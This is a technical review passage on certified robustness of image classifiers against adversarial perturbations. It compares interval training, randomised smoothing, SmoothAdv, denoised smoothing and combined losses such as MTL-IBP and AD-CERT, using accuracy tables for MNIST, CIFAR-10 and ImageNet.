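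The poor result for interval training isn't good evidence against the method either. Deshmukh and colleagues trained with intervals at 2/255 but with PGD at 8/255, so the PGD-trained network was trained on perturbations four times as large. They describe gradually increasing the weight of the interval loss, but they don't mention gradually increasing the training radius, which Gowal and colleagues had found necessary. They attribute the failure mainly to the larger number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 image, while acknowledging that image complexity and their unusual architecture might matter too. Input size alone can't be the reason, because Gowal and colleagues certified 50.02% of all CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 (about 0.008) with the same number of inputs, while the interval-trained network in *Veriphi* has 0% at that radius.

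These choices have less effect on the comparison between PGD and standard training, and on CIFAR-10 the shares at least fall as the radius grows. The comparison points in the same direction as the ten-image results on convolutional networks. But until the clean accuracies are known and the MNIST figures are explained, *Veriphi* adds little to the evidence on the size of the certified gain.

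## Randomised smoothing with and without adversarial examples

Randomised smoothing, unlike the deterministic verifiers, works on networks of any size, and it was the first method to certify classifiers on full-sized ImageNet images. With this method, training on a suitable kind of adversarial example raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with a network trained on noisy images. The noise accounts for most of the total improvement over standard training.

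### From a vote to a radius

Take an image x and a trained network, called the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, record the class the network chooses, and repeat. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins the most votes. Let p be the probability that the base classifier chooses this class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to x with an ℓ2 size below

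R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case. Moving the image by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < R. The argument assumes nothing about the network, and p alone can't justify a larger radius. For a two-class linear classifier, R is the true distance to the boundary. Other classifiers can be more robust, so the bound can be smaller than the true distance here too.

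The guarantee covers the vote, not the base classifier, which may have an adversarial example very close to x. The guarantee requires running the network many times for each prediction.

### What the sampling adds

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then draw 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. They compute a lower confidence limit on p from the count and put it into the formula. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. When 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for that class, the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.145, slightly less than the 1.163 that p = 0.99 would give.

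The confidence level is 99.9%, so for any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the prediction can change. Over 10,000 test images, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising. The deterministic bounds in the earlier sections do not have this risk.

Sampling also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5, even a classifier that always gives the same answer can't get a radius above about 1.9. Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise.

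### Why these radii are not comparable with ℓ∞ bounds

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 of that range each. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ∞ limit of r allows an ℓ2 distance of up to r√d, and √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255, although 0.5 is a much larger number than 8/255 (0.031). Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

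Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ certificate is valid but conservative, because the ℓ2 certificate must also cover changes concentrated in a few pixels. The reverse conversion is just as conservative, since an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only r.

### Training for the vote

Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 14 and a full-sized ImageNet image by about 97, although the certified radii are around 1. Standard training doesn't include images this noisy, so a network trained that way can't be expected to classify them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, using the same σ as in certification.

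A second method keeps the noise and adds adversarial examples. Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), call it SmoothAdv. (Some of the same people wrote the paper on the convex relaxation barrier.) The attack targets the smoothed classifier. If F(x)ᵧ is the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class y, the attacker looks for the x′ within ℓ2 distance ε of x that maximises

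−log E[F(x′ + δ)ᵧ]

where E is the average over the noise δ. Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that averages the losses, E[−log F(x′ + δ)ᵧ], and found it ineffective.

The order of averaging and taking the loss matters. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the other half. An attacker could push the second half down to 0.0001, which barely changes the average probability because the probability on those copies is already near zero. Or the attacker could push the first half from 0.9 to 0.4, which more than halves the average. The average of the losses rises by 1.15 for the useless change and by only 0.41 for the useful one, whereas the loss of the average rises by 0.001 for the useless change and by 0.81 for the useful one.

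The exact gradient of the SmoothAdv objective would require an average over all possible noise. Salman and colleagues draw m noise samples δ₁, …, δₘ instead and use

∇ₓ′ ( −log( (1/m) Σ F(x′ + δᵢ)ᵧ ) )

This estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean, but it approaches the exact gradient as m grows. They also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradients of the network, but it produced a weak attack, probably because it varied too much between samples.

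In training, the attack takes two to ten steps on CIFAR-10 and one or two on ImageNet, with the same noise samples at every step. The network then trains on the attacked image with those samples added to it. Each extra sample requires another run of the network, so the number of samples, m, is at most 8 in training, compared with up to 128 in attacks on a finished classifier.

SmoothAdv trains at the attacked image, but the certificate depends on the vote at the clean one. The flat-boundary case suggests how this training can improve the clean vote. With σ = 0.5, if 60% of the noisy copies are still correct after an attack of size 0.5, about 89% are correct at the clean image, and the certified radius is 0.63. With other boundaries the clean vote can be lower, so the training alone does not guarantee a certified radius. Large weights that cancel weakened the interval bound in the two-unit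 example, but they do not weaken this certificate, because it depends only on the classes the network predicts.

### Noise alone against noise with adversarial examples

The table compares the three kinds of training under the same certificate. The figures for standard training come from *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which used the same architectures (a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet).

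| Certified accuracy | Standard training | Noise | Noise and SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 7% | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 22% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 37% | 45% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 55 points higher with SmoothAdv than with standard training. Noise alone accounts for 40 of those points, and the adversarial examples add the other 15. Comparing SmoothAdv only with standard training therefore greatly overstates the effect of adversarial training.

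The 7% in the first row is not a sign of robustness, because smoothing reduced that network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 10%, which is what guessing achieves. A classifier that gave the same answer to every image would be certified on 10% of them at any radius up to the sampling cap. The low figures show that the unsmoothed network fails on images with heavy noise, not that it is fragile at these radii.

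#### How much of the gain comes from choosing the best network

Each SmoothAdv figure is the best result from a large grid of settings, including σ, ε, the number of attack steps and m, while the noise baseline varies only σ. Picking the highest test score at each radius favours the method with more settings to choose from. On ImageNet, each figure also has a standard error of about two points because the test sample has only 500 images. In a detailed appendix table in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, the best entry at radius 1.0 is 43%, not 45%.

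Comparing individual networks is fairer. The networks below are CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5. The attack used two steps and one noise sample, with a variant of PGD that searches for the nearest adversarial example.

| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 65% | 55% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 64% | 56% | 46% | 30% | 15% |
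| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 57% | 52% | 46% | 33% | 23% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 47% | 45% | 41% | 35% | 26% |

The gain remains even when the best network is not chosen separately for each radius. Training at ε = 0.25 lowers accuracy on clean images by one percentage point and raises certified accuracy at every other radius shown. Training on stronger attacks shifts the benefit towards large radii and reduces accuracy at small ones, so no single network achieves all the figures in the first table. Adversarial training doesn't always help. With σ = 1.0, training on two-step PGD attacks at ε = 0.25 left certified accuracy at 34% for radius 0.5 and 22% for radius 1.0, the same as training with noise alone.

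#### Is the smoothed classifier more robust, or only easier to certify?

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack the classifiers trained with noise alone, with enough noise samples that adding more made no visible difference. Under attack, these classifiers were less accurate than the SmoothAdv-trained classifiers were certified to be. Sampling error aside, training on adversarial examples therefore made the smoothed classifiers harder to fool.

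The votes also became more decisive. At radius 1.0, the certification procedure abstained on 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images for the best noise-trained classifier and on 5.8% for the best SmoothAdv one.

Extra data helped mostly at small radii. Pre-training on a shrunken version of ImageNet raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25, but left it at 38% at radius 1.0.

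#### Against interval training

Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii allows a rough comparison of smoothing with certified training. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best SmoothAdv classifier had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 50.0% for interval training. Salman and colleagues chose that classifier from a pool that included networks trained with extra data. At 8/255, interval training did better. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% with it, whereas SmoothAdv without extra data certified 29% and 24% at the radii on either side of the required ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Because of the conversion between norms, smoothing can have the lower certified accuracy in this comparison even if its classifier is more robust.

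### Ordinary adversarial training under the same certificate

SmoothAdv's adversarial examples already include noise. Salman and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary PGD examples made against the base classifier, with and without noise added afterwards. Both methods gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

In that comparison, SmoothAdv used one noise sample per image (m = 1), so the loss of the average equalled the average of the losses. Its advantage must therefore have come from attacking the noisy image instead of the clean one. The same applies to every SmoothAdv network for ImageNet, since all of them used m = 1.

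In *Adversarial Boot Camp*, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) certified an ImageNet network that others had trained by ordinary adversarial training, with ℓ2 PGD attacks of size 3.0. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, its median certified radius was 0.079, compared with zero for a standard network, but its mean radius was lower, at 0.113 compared with 0.145. The paper gives no accuracies with these radii, so some of the large ones may belong to images that a network classifies consistently but wrongly. Either way, the effect is small. An attack of size 3.0 moves an image much less than the noise does, which moves it by about 97, so robustness to the attack may be a poor guide to the smoothed network's vote.

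Campbell and colleagues then retrained the same network for one epoch. The new loss kept the network's outputs close to the old ones while penalising steep gradients, and they added noise to half of the images. The median radius rose to 0.423 and the mean to 0.419. The comparison doesn't include a standard network retrained the same way, so it can't show whether the earlier adversarial training helped.

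They also computed a different lower bound, based on the averaged class probabilities instead of the votes, and SmoothAdv did worse on it. On ImageNet, the median bound was 0.160 for a SmoothAdv network and 0.200 for a noise-trained one. Under PGD attack the order reversed, with median distances of 3.56 for the SmoothAdv network and 2.68 for the noise-trained one. This bound is weaker than the one from votes because it assumes that the probabilities always change at the fastest possible rate. It is also lower for a network that assigns less probability to its chosen class, even when nearly all the noisy copies receive the same label. The result is therefore poor evidence that SmoothAdv reduces robustness, but it shows that the choice of bound can change the ranking of training methods even within smoothing.

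### Stability training

If most of the gain comes from noise, a better way of training on noise might make adversarial examples unnecessary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proposed one before SmoothAdv existed. Their method, stability training, minimises

loss(x) + γ · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

where δ is Gaussian noise and D is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities on the clean image and on the noisy one. The first term teaches the network the correct class, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when noise is added. A larger γ puts more weight on agreement. The method needs no search for adversarial examples.

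Li and colleagues report that stability training significantly improves certified bounds, but their results aren't directly comparable with SmoothAdv's because they used an earlier, looser certificate. When σ = 0.5 and the top two classes get 90% and 10% of the votes, their certificate gives a radius of about 0.52, while Cohen and colleagues' newer one gives 0.64. A fair test would certify both kinds of network with the newer certificate.

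Adversarial logit pairing, a related method, uses the same kind of penalty but with an adversarial example in place of the noisy image. Li and colleagues note that later work found this method did not make networks robust. They don't claim that stability training makes networks robust by itself either, since their guarantee depends on adding noise at test time.

Later methods also train for smoothing without adversarial examples. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes two. MACER trains the network to enlarge the certified radius directly, and Consistency trains it to give stable answers near each image. SmoothAdv thus shows that adversarial examples improve on plain noise training, but not that they are the only way to improve on it.

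### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an unchanged classifier. The two networks together serve as the base classifier for smoothing, so the same certificate applies.

Salman and colleagues trained such denoisers for classifiers with standard training. One training objective was to reproduce the clean image. Another was to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one, and this worked better on CIFAR-10. Denoisers trained with access to the classifier's gradients raised its certified accuracy there from 7% to 56% at radius 0.25 and from 3% to 41% at radius 0.5. Noise-trained networks reached 59% and 45%. The classifier's weights hadn't changed, so its low scores without the denoiser came from unfamiliar noise. The gap between the denoiser and noise training was wider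 on ImageNet, at 33% compared with 52% at radius 0.5.

*Denoised Smoothing* required a new denoiser for each noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced these denoisers with an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from images. The method picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and subtracts the noise that the model predicts at that step. If the model removed the noise perfectly, the classifier would be as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier has to train on adversarial examples.

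Many researchers adopted this design. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) describes it as state of the art, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers this way. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) argues that the separate classifier limits the results and instead uses the diffusion model itself to classify the noisy images.

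Hedayatnia and colleagues return to adversarial training to improve the separate classifier. When the diffusion model predicts the noise imperfectly, the classifier receives

clean image + σ · (true noise − predicted noise)

in units where the noise has standard deviation 1. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the denoised images moved further from the originals as σ increased. A classifier trained only on clean images may misread them.

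Their method searches for noise that makes this problem as bad as possible. It starts from a random Gaussian sample, passes the noisy image through the denoiser and classifier, and adjusts the noise in several PGD-like steps to raise the classification loss. The classifier then trains on the resulting denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues report significant gains in certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that adversarial search can still help when a diffusion model removes the noise.

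However, the adversary here chooses the noise rather than a small change to the image, so the result only indirectly supports training on adversarial examples in the usual sense. Any training on denoised images also lets the classifier adapt to the denoiser's errors. The gain from the adversarial search is therefore the improvement over a classifier fine-tuned on images that were given ordinary random noise and then denoised.

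## Adversarial examples combined with training on the bound itself

When training uses only attacks or noise, any rise in the certified bound is a side effect, whereas certified training puts the bound into the loss. Adversarial examples still help certified training in practice, mostly at small radii, even though an upper bound on the worst-case loss already covers every attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best-known way of adding them to interval training raises certified accuracy by about 8 percentage points and clean accuracy by about 11. At 8/255, it raises clean accuracy by about 6 points but barely raises certified accuracy.

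### Training on intervals alone

Interval training, usually called IBP training, runs interval propagation on every training image. This gives a lower limit mᵢ on the margin between the correct class and each wrong class i. The loss is then

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with each margin replaced by its lower limit, which makes it an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The interval calculation consists of sums and ReLUs, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An untrained network's intervals are far too wide to learn from at the full radius, so training starts at ε = 0 and raises the radius gradually.

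Training on the bound itself greatly reduces clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main certified training methods on one seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave a clean accuracy of 91.27%. IBP training gave 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255, while PGD training gave 88.67% and 78.71%. Most of the loss therefore comes from training on intervals rather than from training for robustness in general.

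This drawback arises because intervals do not account for cancellation between units, as in the two-unit network. IBP training penalises such cancellation even when it is harmless, so it pushes the network towards smaller weights and simpler features.

In return, the finished network is easy to certify. At 2/255, the IBP-trained network had 56.10% accuracy under attack, and a complete verifier certified 55.99%.

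### The paradox of certified training

Researchers have often found that training with a tighter relaxation produces a worse network, even though the training signal should be closer to the true worst case. Jovanović and colleagues named this the paradox of certified training in 2022. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses intervals for the hidden units and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output. The figures below come from Mao and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

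| Certified accuracy | IBP training | CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% |

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to the shape of the loss. Tighter relaxations can make it discontinuous, or so sensitive to the weights that gradient descent works badly. A jump can arise, for example, from CROWN's rule for choosing lines. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 1.01, CROWN gives its lower line a slope of 1, and the lowest value on that line is −1. If a small change in the weights shrinks the range to −1 to 0.99, the slope becomes 0 and the lowest value jumps to 0. The gradient does not capture this jump because it describes only smooth change. The interval method gives a lower limit of 0 in both cases.

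The table shows the paradox only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, also found that it disappears at small ℓ∞ radii and for ℓ2 perturbations. In those settings, the tightest relaxation they tried, a linear one called COAP, generally produced the networks with the highest accuracy under attack. This suggests that the paradox is mainly a problem at larger ℓ∞ radii. Still, the methods that now reach the highest certified accuracy on ReLU networks use plain interval bounds and make up for their looseness with adversarial examples.

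### COLT and SABR

COLT (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) was an early method that combined attacks with relaxations. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as attacking the network's hidden layers. COLT trains in stages, and at each stage it computes a relaxed set containing every value that a hidden layer can take for inputs within ε of the image. It then searches that set, instead of the set of permitted images, for the point that most increases the loss, and trains the later layers on that point. The set includes values that no permitted image can produce, so the later layers learn to withstand the relaxation's errors as well as real attacks.

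COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's published figures from the same year were 53.97% certified and 71.52% clean. At 8/255, COLT certified 27.5%, against 33.38% for CROWN-IBP. The networks and verifiers differed, so these comparisons are rough. A later method, TAPS, also splits the network, using intervals for the first part and PGD for the second.

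SABR (Müller et al., 2023) applies the interval bound to a smaller region. It runs PGD to find an adversarial example, then places a box of radius λε around that point, moving the centre inwards if needed to keep the box within the permitted region. It then computes the interval loss for the box. This is adversarial training when λ = 0 and IBP training when λ = 1.

On the two-unit network at ε = 0.3, the lower limit on the margin over SABR's box is

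1 + k(0.5 − 0.6λ)

IBP training (λ = 1) favors k = 1, as shown earlier. For any λ below about 0.83, the limit is higher for k = 10, so SABR favors the network with the larger weights. A small box therefore lets the network keep useful cancellations that a full-sized box would remove. However, SABR's loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the box leaves out most of the region. A verifier has to check the whole region after training to prove robustness.

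When Mao and colleagues retrained the methods to compare them, SABR certified 63.61% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, nearly 8 points more than IBP training, and its clean accuracy was 10 points higher. At 8/255, it certified 35.34%, almost the same as IBP training.

### MTL-IBP and the weight on the bound

De Palma and colleagues proposed a simpler combination, MTL-IBP, which averages the two losses:

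L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

Here L_adv is the loss on an adversarial example. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. The value of α stayed constant during training instead of increasing, and was tuned separately for each data set and radius.

In the two-unit network, training favors k = 10 when α is below about 0.36 and k = 1 when it is above. At ε = 0.3, the margin under attack is 1.5 for k = 1 and 6 for k = 10, and the interval lower bounds on that margin are 0.9 and 0. At α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.22 for k = 1 and 0.07 for k = 10, so training favors k = 10. At α = 0.5, the losses are 0.27 and 0.35, so training favors k = 1, which the interval bound can certify.

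The table gives Mao and colleagues' results for real networks at both ends of the scale and for a tuned α in between. They tuned each method separately, so the rows differ in more than α. The middle column shows accuracy under strong attacks, measured with the AutoAttack suite for PGD training and with PGD plus a branch-and-bound search for the other two methods.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
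|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, PGD training (α = 0) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP (tuned α) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 2/255, IBP training (α = 1) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 8/255, PGD training (α = 0) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP (tuned α) | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| 8/255, IBP training (α = 1) | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each, which is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 26%. The table has no certified figure for standard training, so it can't show whether PGD training alone raised the bound, but it does show that PGD training alone falls far short of MTL-IBP at 2/255.

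At 2/255, MTL-IBP training made the network more robust than IBP training did, not just easier to certify. The IBP-trained network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.10%, while the MTL-IBP network's is at least 64.41%. At 8/255, the ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so the two networks may be equally robust.

At 2/255, going from PGD training to MTL-IBP raises certified accuracy by more than 60 points but lowers accuracy under attack by nearly 5. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples on the PGD-trained network, this probably means the bound improved because the network became easier to certify, while its actual robustness declined somewhat.

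#### The sweep within one recipe

De Palma and colleagues varied only α and tested each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α grew. Accuracy under attack and accuracy certified by a complete verifier changed less steadily, and in some settings rose and then fell. The best trade-off was at α between 0.001 and 0.01 for 2/255, and around 0.5 for 8/255.

On the full test set, raising α near its best value increased certified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy. At radius 2/255, raising α from 0.003 to 0.007 changed certified accuracy from 62.43% to 63.33% and clean accuracy from 79.86% to 79.26%. At 8/255, raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy by 1.6 points, from 33.84% to 35.44%, but lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points, from 57.15% to 53.35%.

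The best α depends on the verifier that will check the network. When ε is small, a complete verifier can resolve many unstable units by itself and needs only a little help from training. At larger radii branch and bound is less effective, so training must do more of the work. De Palma and colleagues checked the same MTL-IBP networks with three levels of verification:

| Certified accuracy of MTL-IBP networks, CIFAR-10 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
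|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 0.00% | 34.64% |
| Better of CROWN and intervals | 51.35% | 34.64% |
| Complete verifier | 63.24% | 35.44% |

At a radius of 2/255, interval bounds certify no inputs on a network whose training loss included an interval bound. An evaluation using only intervals would rank this network far below a less robust IBP-trained one. Measuring the gain from adversarial examples at small radii therefore requires a strong verifier and enough computing time to run it.

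### What the adversarial examples themselves contribute

Lowering α from 1 both brings in adversarial examples and weakens the interval penalty, and either change could account for the improvement. To help separate the two effects, De Palma and colleagues replaced the adversarial example in the MTL-IBP loss with the clean image and raised α to make up for the lost robustness.

| MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, trained with | Clean | Certified |
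|---|---|---|
| 2/255, clean images | 81.22% | 36.09% |
| 2/255, FGSM examples | 79.70% | 62.67% |
| 2/255, PGD examples | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| 8/255, clean images | 55.62% | 33.62% |
| 8/255, FGSM examples | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| 8/255, PGD examples | 53.30% | 35.19% |

At 2/255, the networks have similar clean accuracy, but the one trained on PGD examples has 27 points higher certified accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial examples raise certified accuracy when the bound is already in the loss. CC-IBP, a second combined loss from the same paper, gave a similar gain of 25 points.

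If α rises to 1, the clean-image version becomes IBP training, which certifies about 56% of images. The combined loss improves on this best result without attacks by about 8 points, not 27, if only certified accuracy matters. The gain is far larger for someone who also wants to keep clean accuracy near 80%.

At 8/255, the gain is small. The network trained on FGSM examples has 1.8 points higher certified accuracy than the one trained on clean images, but 2.3 points lower clean accuracy. A fairer comparison uses the adversarially trained network with α = 0.3, which beats the clean-image network by 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in certified accuracy.

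Using an attack matters much more than how strong it is. Eight-step PGD improved on single-step FGSM by about half a point at 2/255, and FGSM was slightly ahead at 8/255. The size of the attack may matter more than its strength. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues let the attacker change pixels by up to 4.2/255 but computed the interval bound at 2/255. They adopted the larger attack to improve performance, so part of the gain at this radius may come from training on attacks larger than those the certificate covers.

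#### Does the combined loss work by approximating the worst case?

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP training overestimates it, so a mixture could work by closely approximating the true value. SABR and TAPS were designed to do this. De Palma and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with different values of α and using branch and bound to estimate each network's worst-case loss on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images.

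The best trade-offs came from inaccurate training losses, which were too high on average at 2/255 and too low at 8/255. The SABR results also count against the idea that a more accurate loss produces a better network. At 2/255, SABR was run with a region of radius 4.2/255, so its small box could lie entirely outside the set of permitted changes, yet it still certified 63.33% of images. The successful methods all have a parameter that sets the balance between the attack and the bound, which lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up for easier verification.

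The approach also works on larger data sets. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Mao and colleagues report certified accuracies of 27.73% for MTL-IBP and 19.82% for IBP training. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, MTL-IBP reached 12.13%, about twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with IBP alone, although the networks and verifiers differed.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

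AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the adversarial part of the loss. It starts with a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training and stays fixed. A student network of the same design then learns from

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x ‖ student's probabilities at x′) + α · L_IBP

where x is the clean image and x′ is a PGD example made against the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they match. The student thus learns to give the same answer under attack as the teacher gives on the clean image. The teacher plays no part in the interval bound.

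Melis and colleagues prove that the KL term has the same effect on the student as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the student always has an incentive to widen it. With a teacher, the best margin is finite. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the student's target margin between them is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. It might also discourage large weights, which widen the intervals, but they didn't test that.

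| Certified accuracy | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.37% | 98.53% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.90% | 93.98% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.41% | 65.08% | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.41% | 35.84% | 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 27.73% | 28.19% | 0.46 |

All five gains are small enough that other differences could explain them. The MTL-IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues, who used a different complete verifier, so part of each gain may come from the verifier. Melis and colleagues trained both AD-CERT and MTL-IBP three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mean certified accuracy was 35.78% for AD-CERT (standard deviation 0.15 points) and 35.05% for MTL-IBP (0.90 points), so the difference is smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation. The improvement in accuracy under AutoAttack is clearer, with means of 36.75% for AD-CERT (0.07 points)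 and 35.42% for MTL-IBP (0.30 points).

The teacher's own robustness seems to explain only part of the gain. At 8/255, when Melis and colleagues used a teacher without adversarial training, certified accuracy fell by about half a point, to 35.37%, though the student still trained on adversarial examples. Those examples matter much more for robustness under attack. In a separate test at 2/255 without the interval term, a student that matched an adversarially trained teacher only on clean images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one that matched it on adversarial examples had 73.62%, slightly more than the teacher's 72.41%.

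The interval term made the student easier to certify than the teacher, but less accurate. At 2/255, the verifier certified none of the ten images tried on the teacher, and 65.08% of all images for the student. Clean accuracy fell from 88.67% to 79.21%, and accuracy under attack fell by 4 points. At 8/255, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points. Certifying the test set at 2/255 took about three days on part of a modern graphics processor.

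In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) proposed CC-DIST, another way to use such a teacher. It trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities, and includes interval bounds on those features in the match. At 2/255, its published certified accuracy is 64.60%, half a point below AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is 81.55%, more than 2 points above AD-CERT's. Melis and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of only 59.80% when they ran CC-DIST in their own set-up, but they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

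SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any of these methods and 4.6 points more than AD-CERT. At this radius, the choice of architecture has therefore made more difference to the certified bound than adversarial examples have. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94%.

### Where certified training makes networks less robust

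All the comparisons so far rate networks by what a verifier can prove, which favours methods that include the bound in the loss. De Bartolomeis and colleagues instead rated networks by how well they resisted AutoAttack. They compared PGD-style adversarial training with four kinds of certified training, including IBP, CROWN-IBP and COAP.

Adversarial training generally had lower error than the best certified method on both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the certified method's error was up to 25 points higher on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.1, where the best certified method had the lower error under attack.

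To find the cause, they used artificial data in which the two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other. The gap between the training methods widened as the attack radius grew or the spheres moved closer together. It also widened when they gave the attacker more directions to choose from, which made it more likely that one led towards the other class. They trace these effects to unstable units. A linear relaxation is loose only for those units, so training on the relaxation discourages them, and the network loses flexibility it needs when the classes are close.

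These results do not contradict the higher certified accuracy of certified training, because the study measures errors found by attacks and does not test whether the adversarially trained networks can be proved robust. However, a network with a larger certified bound can be less robust, as was probably the case for MTL-IBP compared with PGD training at 2/255.

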